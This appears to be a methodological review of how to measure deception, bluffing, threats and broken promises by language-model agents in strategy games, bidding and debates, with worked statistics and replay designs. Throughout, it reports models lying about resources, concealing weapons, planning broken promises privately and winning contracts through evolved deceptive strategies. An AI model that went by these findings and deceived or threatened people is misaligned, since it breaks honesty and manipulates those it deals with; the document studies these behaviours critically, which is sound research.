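A model judge can take context into account, but someone has to check its labels. The simplest check is the share of messages on which two labellers agree. This can be misleading when one label is very common, because two people who label almost everything "harmless" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

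κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In a check on 50 messages, Duffy and colleagues' promise judges agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.5. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 68% agreement, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. All the judges were GPT-4o at different temperatures, so the check measures GPT-4o's consistency and is weak evidence of its accuracy.

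Agreement tends to be higher when the judge can look up the truth. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that bid for contracts. It gave the judge, GPT-4o, each bidder's real costs and abilities, and GPT-4o's labels for turns containing a falsehood matched human labels with a kappa of 0.86. Rhetorical categories are harder to agree on. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 128 messages for eight tactics and reached 0.68 on AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when categories are unbalanced. Models easily identified apologies and compliments but had trouble with "personal thoughts".

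### What makes a threat credible

To judge whether a threat worked, a coder needs to record what was claimed, whether it was true, and what the target could do about it. On turn 16 of one of Ricci's matches, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 uranium and a working missile silo, and that GLM could accept peace or face defeat. DeepSeek actually had 24 uranium, one short of a bomb. GLM had 11 and couldn't reach the silo in time to destroy it.

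| Question for the coder | DeepSeek's threat |
|---|---|
| What did the sender demand? | Immediate peace, which ends the match in a draw |
| Would carrying out the threat have paid? | Yes, a launch that the opponent doesn't match wins the game |
| Did the target comply? | Yes |
| Did the sender carry out the threat? | No, the match was over |
| What did each side gain? | 1 point each |

This was the only one of 14 peace proposals that an opponent accepted. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so a draw was better for DeepSeek than playing on only if its chance of winning was below one in three. DeepSeek was probably a turn away from a winning launch, so its successful threat probably lost it, in expectation, most of the two extra points for a win. A coder who recorded only whether the target complied would miss this loss.

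A threat is credible if the sender would still want to carry it out after the target refuses. DeepSeek's threat was credible, even though its claim about the uranium was false, because launching as soon as possible was its best move regardless of GLM's reply. Suppose instead that the owner of a vending machine threatens to sell soda below cost for a month unless a rival leaves the corner. Carrying out the threat would lose money every day, so the rival has good reason to doubt it. The threat becomes more credible if the owner expects other rivals later and wants to scare them off. This reason did not apply across Ricci's matches, because the models kept no memory from one match to the next.

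Giving in to a threat can be sensible even when the threat is probably empty. If the target would lose h if the threat were carried out and c by giving in, and the chance that the sender carries it out is q, the target should give in when q × h is greater than c. For example, a 20% risk of losing $100 is worth up to $20 to avoid.

Ricci's game also had formal ultimatums, which demanded surrender by a certain turn. A player who accepted got half a point and the sender got 3. Leaving draws aside, accepting made sense only if the player's chance of winning was below one in six. Targets accepted 3 of the 59 ultimatums, refused 53 and ignored 3. The senders may have made their demands too early, or the targets may have been too stubborn. Recording what happened after each refusal would help show which.

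### When a bluff breaks even

Suppose a poker player with a worthless hand bets 50 chips into a pot of 100. The bluff wins 100 chips if the opponent folds and loses 50 if the opponent calls. If a fraction f of these bluffs succeed, the average gain is 100f − 50(1 − f), which is zero when f is 1/3. More generally, a bluff of B chips into a pot of P breaks even at a success rate of B / (P + B), assuming the hand can't win if the opponent calls.

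A player whose bluffs fail two times in three therefore breaks even, though the failures may look reckless in a transcript. Even if a persona's bluffs work half the time, it takes about 35 of them to measure the success rate precisely enough that the 95% margin of error excludes the break-even rate of one in three.

The success rate also depends on how often the player bluffs. As in Kuhn poker, with these bet sizes a good opponent will always call once more than one bet in four is a bluff. Experimenters should therefore record both how often a persona bluffs and how often its bluffs succeed.

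A player may lose nothing immediately by sending a false message. If GLM had ignored DeepSeek's claim about its uranium, DeepSeek would have lost no chips, points or units. Any chance of success justifies such a lie, unless the opponent discovers it and stops believing the sender. If a lie would gain 100 points when it works, and discovery would lose the sender 50 points in later rounds, the break-even success rate is again one in three. Measuring that later loss requires following the players well beyond the next move.

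### Deception in Among Us

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) tested whether deceptive messages predict winning in a text version of Among Us. A few players are secretly impostors, who try to kill the others (the crew) without getting caught. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player. Copies of one model, Llama 3.2, played 1,100 games in groups of four to eight.

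Gemini sorted the deceptive statements into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (being vague or evasive). On 50 sample statements, Gemini's labels matched the human coders' labels 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. About 91% of deceptive statements were equivocation, and 2% were falsification.

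None of the three types predicted who won. Each additional falsification was associated with 18% lower odds of winning, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance, and equivocation made no difference. Llama 3.2 is a weak model by current standards, so a model that lies better might get different results.

Deception increased with the number of ejections, with a correlation of 0.57 for equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger see this as a response to growing suspicion. It may also be because players made more statements overall. Each ejection requires a meeting, and the survivors speak for three rounds at every meeting, so a game with more ejections will usually contain more statements of every kind. A better test would compare the share of each player's statements that are deceptive before and after others accuse them.

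The study also sorted 34,882 statements by what they were meant to do, such as directing others or asserting a fact, and this coding looks less reliable. It classified 98% of statements as directives, but when Gemini labelled the whole set three times, all three labels matched for only 41% of statements. If each run had labelled 98% as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer statements as directives.

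### Deceiving by saying nothing

Coding messages can also make a ruthless player look honest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated settlement, with prompts that didn't mention deception. Agents with shared goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. The competing agents looked more honest partly because they stopped talking and hoarded resources. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents had planned to deceive, they withheld information instead of sending deceptive messages.

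One remedy is to start from the moves and check whether the player mentioned them. Ricci found that models mentioned nuclear weapons in only 14% of the turns in which they built a missile silo, but announced 41% of tank production. The models seem to have concealed the more important weapon, but Ricci cautions that they may have forgotten to mention the silo, since messages were optional.

### Permission to lie

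The bidding study by Ying and colleagues seems to support opposite conclusions about whether deception helps. Two models compete for a contract, and a third, GPT-4o, plays the client. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants.

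Some bidders had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves if it would help them win, while the others were told only to highlight their strengths. When each bidder made a single pitch, permission raised the share of pitches containing a falsehood for all six models. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%. Win rates changed by at most four percentage points, or two scenarios out of 50.

In the version with several rounds of debate, permission couldn't have raised win rates overall, because both bidders received it and exactly one won each contract. When Kimi K2 debated Qwen3-Max, both models lied more with permission. Kimi's win rate fell from 80% to 66%, and Qwen's rose from 20% to 34%. Ying and colleagues cite Kimi's decline as evidence that restraint works better, but the same result could be used to argue that lying helped Qwen. A proper test would give permission to only one bidder.

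Ying and colleagues then let one bidder review a session and rewrite its strategy, a process they call evolution. Qwen's win rate with permission to lie rose from 12% to 56%, and its share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 70% to 82%. GPT-5's win rate without explicit permission rose from 6% to 48%, and it also lied more. All six models won more and lied in more of their turns after the rewrite, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "deception wins".

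The two results are compatible. A bidder with permission knows that it may lie, but reviewing a past session also shows it what the client responded to. The bidder may have won more because it lied more convincingly, because it learned to address the client's concerns, or both.

Ying and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling some bidders to evolve honest strategies. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract under this instruction. But the instruction didn't produce an honest comparison group. The auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of these bidders' turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders with no such guidance. The best evidence that deception helps bidders win comes from nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every contract with a strategy evolved for deception and 67% with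 one evolved for honesty.

The study also counts a contract as a success when the winner loses money on it, so a model that lies to get bad contracts could have an excellent win rate and still go bankrupt. For example, the developer who needs $6,500 would lose $1,500 if it got the job by promising to do it for $5,000.

### Who gains from a broken promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, sorted broken promises by their consequences. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then asked it to choose its real move. Across six games with three to five players, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

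| Type of broken promise | Effect on the player's own payoff | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gain | Gain or no change | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gain | Loss | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Loss or no change | Gain | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Loss or no change | Loss or no change | 19.3% |

The last column counts only scenarios where that type of broken promise was possible. This matters when comparing personas across games, because in some games every profitable broken promise hurts the group, and in others none does.

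The payoffs in the table assume that everyone else keeps their promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish gives 5 and adds 2. If all five order cheap dishes, each gets 3 points. If one person breaks a promise to order the cheap dish, that person gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. But if all five break that promise, each gets 2. A coder would label all five lies as profitable, though everyone got less than if they had all kept their promises.

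For most of the broken promises, a judge model found little or no acknowledgment of the announcement in the playing model's reasoning, perhaps because the models hadn't chosen the announcements and treated them as background information.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The plan shows whether a broken promise was a planned lie or a change of mind. In the cases with the most broken promises, the private plan contained the lie more than 90% of the time. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to give up some payoff for the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were planned.

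The rate of broken promises was a poor guide to payoff. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements when playing with copies of itself and averaged 2.99 points. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% and averaged 2.00. Llama cooperated, announcing expensive dishes but ordering cheap ones, while GPT-5.2 ended up ordering expensive ones.

Announcements can also become honest without any change in payoff. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, about 90% of their announcements were false in the opening round. They said they would order cheap dishes and then ordered expensive ones. A few rounds later, they truthfully announced expensive dishes. They earned 2.00 points a round throughout, because their orders never changed.

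A single Llama agent scored far below the other models it played with. It averaged 0.82 points a round with four copies of GPT-5.2, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four copies of Claude, which averaged 2.62. *When Agents Lie* attributes the gap to Llama trusting announcements that the others treated as cheap talk.

The payoffs support part of that explanation. If the other four players always ordered expensive dishes, Llama must have ordered cheap ones in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. It almost always ordered cheap dishes when playing with copies of itself. So Llama was responding to the other players, but possibly to their earlier orders as well as their words. Running the same groups without announcements would show how much of the difference in payoff came from the messages.

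### Why harsh messages and results mislead

The obvious next step is to compare the payoffs of players who threaten with those of players who don't. In the last four turns of Ricci's nuclear and military victories, the eventual losers sent 168 messages, of which 47 contained a threat or boast. The eventual winners also sent 168, of which 46 did. Individual models varied much more:

| Model | Threats or boasts in endgames it lost | Wins | Losses | Draws |
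|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About half of messages | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | About half of messages | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | Almost none | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Almost none | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Among the models that threatened most, one usually won and one usually lost. The same is true of the models that threatened least. Many of the losers' threats, which Ricci calls bluffs, may have been sincere. Launches were secret until the bomb exploded, so a losing player often couldn't know it was about to lose.

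The tie between winners and losers doesn't prove that threats have no effect, because a player's position affects what it says. In an invented example where threats have no effect, half of all players are ahead late in the game and win 80% of the time, while the other half are behind and win 20% of the time. Of the players who are behind, 60% make threats out of desperation, compared with 20% of those who are ahead. Players who threaten will then win 35% of their games, and players who don't will win 60%. Threats seem to hurt a player's chances, but this is reverse causation, because losing leads to threats.

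Differences in skill can produce the opposite error. Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its games and threatens in 60% of them, while a weak one wins 30% and threatens in 20%. If they play equally often and threats again have no effect, the models will win 60% of the games in which they threaten and about 43% of the others. Real data may contain both distortions, which may partly cancel out, so even a correlation of zero is hard to interpret.

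Success can also lead to hostility. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, relations usually got worse as a player gained territory, and most models wrote more aggressively when relations were bad. A winning player's transcript might therefore be full of harsh messages that did not help it win.

These correlations can be misleading among human players. Li and colleagues used a model to label messages from about 4,000 online Diplomacy games between people. All eight negotiation tactics, including compliments and reassurance, correlated with gaining more supply centers in the same game year. Apologies and reasoning each had a correlation of 0.18 with gains, but apologizing seems unlikely to help a player win territory about as much as reasoning does. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, with correlations of at least 0.83, so the labels may largely reflect how engaged a player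 was.

Li and colleagues adjusted for message length and, when comparing winners with losers, for the number of supply centers each player held. The links remained, but these adjustments can't rule out that skilled players simply negotiate more. None of the eight tactics is a threat, so the study can't show whether threats are linked to winning.

A better approach is to hold the position constant, so that it can't explain differences in the results. Duffy and colleagues saved a moment in a Diplomacy game when every other power considered Turkey an enemy. They replayed the negotiation 20 times for each of six methods of persuasion, with Mistral-Small playing the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies improved relations more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But the test measured how friendly the other powers said they were, not whether Turkey gained territory.

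In the same study, Devstral-Small, a small open model, did better with aggressive instructions. Playing as France, it won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and 9 of 10 with a prompt that included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". It also captured nearly twice as many supply centers with the aggressive prompt.

Winning 9 games instead of 3 is a real gain in performance, but the new prompt changed more than the tone. It included warnings against leaving units idle, instructions to set targets for capturing territory, and examples of support orders. With similar prompts, Mistral-Small left its units in place in 24% of its orders, down from 59%. The conquistador language may have helped, or the gain may have come entirely from the tactical advice. An experimenter would have to change the wording while keeping the advice the same to find out.

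## Changing the wording while keeping the content

Replaying a game can separate the wording of a threat from the situation of the player who made it, which coding messages after the game can't do. The experimenter saves the game just before a message goes out, rewrites only the phrasing, and lets play continue from there. Both versions share the same players and the same history up to that point, so a difference in outcome that persists over many replays must come from the wording.

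### A test in Werewolf

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Werewolf in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. The same DeepSeek model ran all seven players in each game: two werewolves, three villagers, a seer who learns one player's side each night, and a guard who protects one player each night. During the day, the players talk and vote on whom to execute, and at night the werewolves choose a victim. The players also regularly rate one another's reliability from 1 to 10.

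A player in this setup writes a message in two steps. It first chooses a speech act, such as recommending that player 2 vote to execute player 1, and the program stores this choice in a fixed format. The model then turns the speech act into a sentence, which is all the other players see. A rewriter can therefore replace the sentence without changing the stored speech act. In one case, "P1, vote to execute P2 today" became "P1, let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today", followed by the same reason.

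The stored format leaves out a player's reasons, so a rewrite could match it and still drop the argument. Li and colleagues checked every rewrite before it entered the game. A program rejected rewrites that lost a player's number or role, reversed an agreement, or added a hedge such as "maybe". Another model, GPT Luna 5.6, checked that the reasons were still there. If a rewrite failed twice, the game used the original wording. This happened to about 1% of messages when the rewriter changed vocabulary and sentence structure, but to 11% when it made every message blunt, so the results slightly understate any effect of bluntness.

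Li and colleagues played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every day. For each living player, they then replayed the day with only that player's messages rewritten. This gave 289 combinations of player and day. They replayed each combination five times to test vocabulary and sentence structure and ten times to test politeness, for a total of 4,335 replays.

Some of those replays were controls that left the wording unchanged. DeepSeek can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, so a replay may differ from the original game by chance. In the control replays, 14% of the other players' votes differed from the original game in the vocabulary test and 16% in the politeness test. When a speaker used simpler language, about 16% of votes differed, which is about two percentage points more than in the vocabulary test's controls.

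The 289 combinations aren't independent, because several come from each game and an accusation on the first day can affect all of them. Li and colleagues therefore used whole games as the unit of analysis. To get margins of error, they repeatedly drew 30 games at random from their 30, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results. To test for an effect, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the games' results at random and took the average each time. If rewording does nothing, the real average should be typical of these flipped averages, so they counted how often a flipped average was at least as far from zero as the real one.

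### What the rewording changed

The table shows how many more decisions differed from the original game, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Night actions are the choices of whom to attack, inspect or protect.

| Rewording | Compared with | Votes | Night actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | Neutral paraphrase | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.3) | +2.7 (−0.4 to 6.0) |
| Richer language | Neutral paraphrase | +3.9 (1.2 to 6.5) | +3.4 (0.6 to 6.6) |
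| All messages blunt | No rewriting | +1.0 (−0.9 to 2.8) | +2.3 (0.4 to 4.0) |
| All messages friendly | No rewriting | −1.4 (−3.2 to 0.4) | +1.5 (−1.3 to 4.5) |

Four of these intervals exclude zero, but none of the effects is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The vocabulary test included 15 comparisons. If they were independent and wording had no effect, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The correction required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 15, or about 0.003, and it was 0.009. The four-point differences are also partly due to the neutral paraphrases, which happened to change slightly fewer votes than the unaltered replays did. Simpler and richer language each changed about two points more votes than the unaltered replays, well within the margin of error.

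Rewording also had little effect on how far trust ratings moved. They moved by 0.62 points on average in the control replays, and no rewording added more than 0.01 to that. This measure ignores direction, so a rewording that turned one-point rises into one-point falls would leave it unchanged. When Li and colleagues looked at direction, friendly wording had lowered villagers' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points, a tiny effect that may be chance. The share of changed votes has the same limitation, since a changed vote can help the speaker or hurt it. Because each replay ended after one day, the study doesn't show whether wording affected who won.

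Small effects are also hard to rule out with 30 games, though replay can detect large ones when the content changes. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) replayed single messages from people getting help with a board game. Changing a question about a possible move into a request for the solution raised the share of replies that gave the correct answer from 46% to 94%.

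### Did the meaning survive?

The weakest part of the Werewolf study is the claim that the content stayed the same. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which style the rewriter had aimed for, judged a sample of 49 politeness rewrites. Both thought the meaning had survived in only 63% of them.

| Style | Both judges recognised the style | Both judged the meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 100% | 70% |
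| Friendly | 92% | 85% |
| Deferential | 77% | 92% |
| Indirect | 69% | 8% |

One indirect rewrite turned an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting a partner into "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." This removes the accusation, or at least leaves the listener to supply it. Li and colleagues left indirect wording out of the replays for this reason. They also left out deferential wording, whose hedges make the speaker sound less certain.

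That leaves the blunt and friendly styles, where both judges accepted the meaning of 18 out of 23 rewrites. The judges' agreement on meaning was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.14), mainly because one found many more losses than the other. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) reports high agreement among three people who checked 540 rewritten posts from online discussions. They judged whether each post was coherent, followed the instructions and stayed on the same target, which are narrower and easier questions than whether two sentences make the same claim with the same force.

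The rewrites probably changed some of the content along with the wording, but the votes still hardly changed. If the study had found an effect, the lost meaning would be a bigger problem, because we couldn't tell whether the wording or the content had caused the effect.

The study provides little evidence about ruthless talk, though, because a message's politeness doesn't determine whether it is a threat. "Vote to execute P2" is blunt but threatens nobody, while a suspected werewolf who says "I do hope you'll vote with us, since so much can happen at night" is politely making a death threat. In ordinary play, 88% of the messages that Li and colleagues classified were already blunt, so making every message blunt changed little. Their instructions for blunt rewrites also ruled out insults and extra force.

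### Separating a message from the mere presence of text

A model's choice can also change merely because some text precedes it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played four ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every move.

Messages raised payoffs in all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average rose from 2.34 points a round to 2.74. More than half of this gain came from Qwen 2.5 7B, which switched moves every round when it couldn't send messages. Two players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection average 2 points a round, and Qwen earned 1.98 without messages. With them, it cooperated about 91% of the time and earned 2.87.

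To find out what mattered about the messages, Lorè and colleagues went back to recorded decisions and changed only the latest message. They deleted it, swapped it with the model's own message, presented it as coming from the other player, or replaced it with four irrelevant sentences that began "The sky is blue. Grass is green." They then read off the probability the model gave to each move instead of having it choose again. If a model chooses move A with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that its moves differ is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, it is 74%.

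The table shows how much each kind of text lowered this chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean the text made switching more likely.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
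| Partner's message, shown as the model's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Irrelevant facts about the sky and the grass steadied Falcon as much as a real message did. An experimenter who compared only "message" with "no message" would have attributed the effect to what the partner said, even though any text can have it. The content clearly mattered for Qwen, since a real message from the partner beat irrelevant text from the partner by 21 points. The full games had no version with irrelevant text, so it is unclear how much of the gain in payoff came from what the players said.

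Lorè and colleagues also tested a message close to maximizing rhetoric. They replaced the partner's message with either a promise to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or a statement that the partner would prioritize "my own highest possible score". When the partner had just played A, which is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than the friendly one did. When the partner had just played B, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. Averaging over both situations would hide most of this effect, so a test of ruthless messages needs to start from many different points in the game.

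These replays don't measure payoff. A player who always defects and one who always cooperates are equally consistent, and the partner never reacts to the altered message. The selfish and friendly sentences also express different intentions, so they differ in content as well as tone.

### Insults that win debates

The experiments in *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025) also seem to show that hostile language works. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides of questions such as whether to ban gambling, and in some debates one copy had instructions to be toxic. Mild toxicity meant sarcasm and smugness, moderate meant dismissing the other side's arguments as idiotic, and heavy meant open insults. The debate ended when either copy wrote "convinced" or a moderator model judged that the two agreed.

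Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, extended this to two more models and also recorded who won.

| Model | Toxic agent's win rate | Extra length, mild toxicity | Extra length, strongest toxicity tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60–61% | 22% | 25% (moderate) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61–64% | 42% | 74% (heavy) |
| Mistral 24B | 74–75% | 83% | 143% (heavy) |

Toxic agents won more often in all three models, but their debates took longer. Llama mostly refused to produce heavy toxicity. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that toxicity makes an agent more persuasive.

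The toxic agent may simply have been more stubborn. Suppose that each of two polite agents has a 10% chance of conceding in any round. If a toxic agent's chance is only 5% and its opponent's stays at 10%, the toxic agent will win about two-thirds of the debates without its insults persuading anyone, and the debates will last about a third longer. By the same arithmetic, a 61% win rate corresponds to debates about 22% longer, close to what happened with Llama. The other two models' debates lengthened by more than this, which suggests that insults also made their opponents harder to convince. This is only a rough check, because real debates don't have a constant chance of ending. Counting how often the polite agent concedes per round, with and without the insults, would be a direct check.

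The toxic prompt could also have changed other things, such as which arguments the agent chose. This is a general problem with prompting a model to adopt a tone. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports that telling a model to be angry in negotiations changed when it walked away as well as how it wrote. Rewriting finished messages avoids this problem because the sender has already decided what to say.

Even if insults do persuade, winning a debate is different from earning a payoff. An agent loses nothing by writing "convinced" in these debates, so it can give in to stop the insults or because it was trained to be agreeable. In a game with payoffs, it would lose points by giving in. If one vending-machine owner insults the other until it writes "you're right", the first owner gains nothing unless the second also changes its price, because the written concession alone is cheap talk. Werewolf comes closer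 to a real payoff than the debates do, because a player who gives in to the wrong person may vote to execute an ally.

### Running the test on a ruthless persona

An experimenter could have a model with a ruthless persona play a game with fixed payoffs, such as the ten-day price game, and save the game state each time the model has written a message that the opponent hasn't read yet. The experimenter would then list each message's demand, consequence, deadline and any factual claims. Whether a message counts as a threat depends on the items in this list, not on how aggressive it sounds. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) applies the same rule.

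The opponent would then see one of several versions of the message.

| Version | Example | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original, replayed many times | "Price high tomorrow, you worm, or I price low all week." | Chance variation |
| Neutral rewrite | "If you don't price high tomorrow, I will price low all week." | The effect of tone |
| Neutral rewrite made ruthless again | "Price high tomorrow, maggot, or it's low prices from me all week." | Side effects of rewriting |
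| Pointless threat | "Price high tomorrow, you worm, or I bake a pineapple pizza." | Whether the consequence matters |
| No message | | The effect of having a message at all |

The third version deals with changes that a rewriter makes without being asked. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found this problem with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite a badly spelled film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. It also fixed the spelling, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites shows that the first letter made no difference, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that it changed the score by two points.

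This correction works only if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions. That is doubtful for threats, because a model asked to sound ruthless may add commitment ("I will") and a model asked to sound neutral may remove it ("I might"), so people would still need to check the rewrites. An extra control is to replace a different sentence of similar length with filler, as *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) does for notes that AI agents write to themselves. If that changes the opponent's moves as much as rewording the threat does, the threat's wording had no special effect.

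The test includes a pointless threat because models may react to the form of a threat and ignore its content. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, found in preliminary tests that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. They suggest that pointless threats are rare in the text models learn from, so a model may assume that any threat matters to its target. If an opponent gives in as readily to the pizza threat as to the threat of low prices, the persona is exploiting a weakness in that opponent, and the result may not carry over to others.

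The sender should keep seeing its original message while the opponent sees the rewrite. Otherwise, reading its own softened words could change how the sender plays. Each replay should also run to the end of the game so that the experimenter can compare total payoffs, since an opponent that gives in at first might retaliate later.

Detecting a small effect takes many replays. If opponents give in to 30% of neutral messages and 34% of ruthless ones, an experimenter needs about 2,100 independent replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If ruthless wording raises the rate to 50%, fewer than 100 of each are enough. Replays from the same game aren't independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

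If the persona earns more than a neutral prompt in full games but its messages do no better than their neutral rewrites, then its tone did not produce the gain. The extra payoff came from its moves or from the content of its messages. (Crossing tone with objective in the prompt is another way to pull these apart.)

### Why a threat can't be fully separated from its tone

The tone of a threat is evidence about whether the sender will follow through. If the threatened loss is $100 and giving in costs $20, the target should give in only if the chance of follow-through is above 20%. A calm message might suggest a 15% chance and a furious one 25%, so the target should refuse the calm message and give in to the furious one, even though the demand and the threatened consequence are the same.

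Menacing wording could raise a model's payoff mainly by making its threats more believable. But a rewrite that makes a threat more believable also changes what the opponent learns from the message, so it no longer keeps the content the same. Keeping the threat equally believable avoids this problem, but removes the main way the wording could help.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran into this when they built 101 threat scenarios with a switch for an aggressive or calm tone. They told the model that wrote the scenarios that an aggressive tone must not affect how credible or severe the threat was. In one scenario, an airline threatens to cancel a route unless an airport lowers its landing fees, and the aggressive version adds that the airline has "always violently communicated" its concerns. An airport manager could reasonably take that as a sign that the airline means it. (Their published results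 don't use the tone switch.)

In the same scenario, lower fees would cost the airport $30,000 and losing the route would cost it $6.5 million a year, so it should lower its fees even if the chance of cancellation is only 1%, whatever the tone. The stakes need to be chosen carefully, because tone can affect the decision more when the options are closer in value.

Experimenters can partly separate a threat's wording from its content by fixing its credibility outside the message. For example, they could set a 20% chance that a threat is carried out if the opponent refuses to comply, and tell the opponent so. An angry tone would then reveal nothing about whether the threat will be carried out, so any remaining effect on the opponent's moves would come from style alone. Running the same messages without announcing the probability would show how much more effect tone has when the opponent must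 guess whether the sender means it.

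## Bargaining, where harshness can lose the deal

An angry threat may win a concession from one opponent and drive another away. A player who meets harshness in the Prisoner's Dilemma still has to play the next round, but a bargainer can usually leave, and neither side earns anything without a deal. Researchers measuring a ruthless persona's payoff therefore have to include the negotiations where it lost the deal.

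### Counting the deals that fail

Bargainers divide a surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose one vending-machine owner would sell a spare machine for $400 or more, and another would pay up to $500. The surplus is $100, and a price of $470 gives the seller 70% of it.

A bargainer's expected gain is

G = p × s × S

Here p is the chance of reaching a deal, S is the surplus, and s is the share of the surplus the bargainer takes if there is a deal. The table compares a hard seller with a milder one.

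| Seller | Share taken | Negotiations closed | Average gain per completed deal | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70% | 50% | $70 | $35 |
| Mild | 50% | 90% | $50 | $45 |

An experimenter who looked only at completed deals would put the hard seller $20 ahead, but it is $10 behind when failed negotiations are included. To catch up, it would have to close at least 64% of its negotiations, since 0.64 × 70 is about 45. In general, a bargainer who takes k times as large a share as a softer one must close at least 1/k as many deals to break even.

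The formula can mislead when the surplus varies. Suppose half of all negotiations have a surplus of $20 and the other half $180. Two hard sellers each close half their negotiations and take 70% of the surplus. The one who closes only the large ones averages 0.5 × 0.7 × $180 = $63 per negotiation, while the one who closes only the small ones averages $7. A safer method is to average the actual gain from every negotiation, counting each impasse as zero.

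Zero here means what the bargainer could get elsewhere. If a shop would pay $40 for the seller's chair, selling it to someone else for $100 is a gain of $60.

### Insults in the ultimatum game

An early persona experiment shows how a scoring rule can hide impasses. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 negotiate how to split $100. The first player held the money, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The second player either had no persona, was "cunning" and instructed to humiliate and insult its opponent, or was "desperate" and instructed to beg. Each version played 80 games.

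The cunning player won 82% of the games that weren't ties, meaning it got more than the other player. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than $50. Yet the cunning player's average payoff was only about $49, much the same as without the persona, because some talks collapsed or ran out of time and left both players with zero. Those games counted as ties, so the win rate excluded the deals that the insults may have lost. If the cunning player got $60 in a typical agreement, it must have failed to agree in about 18% of games.

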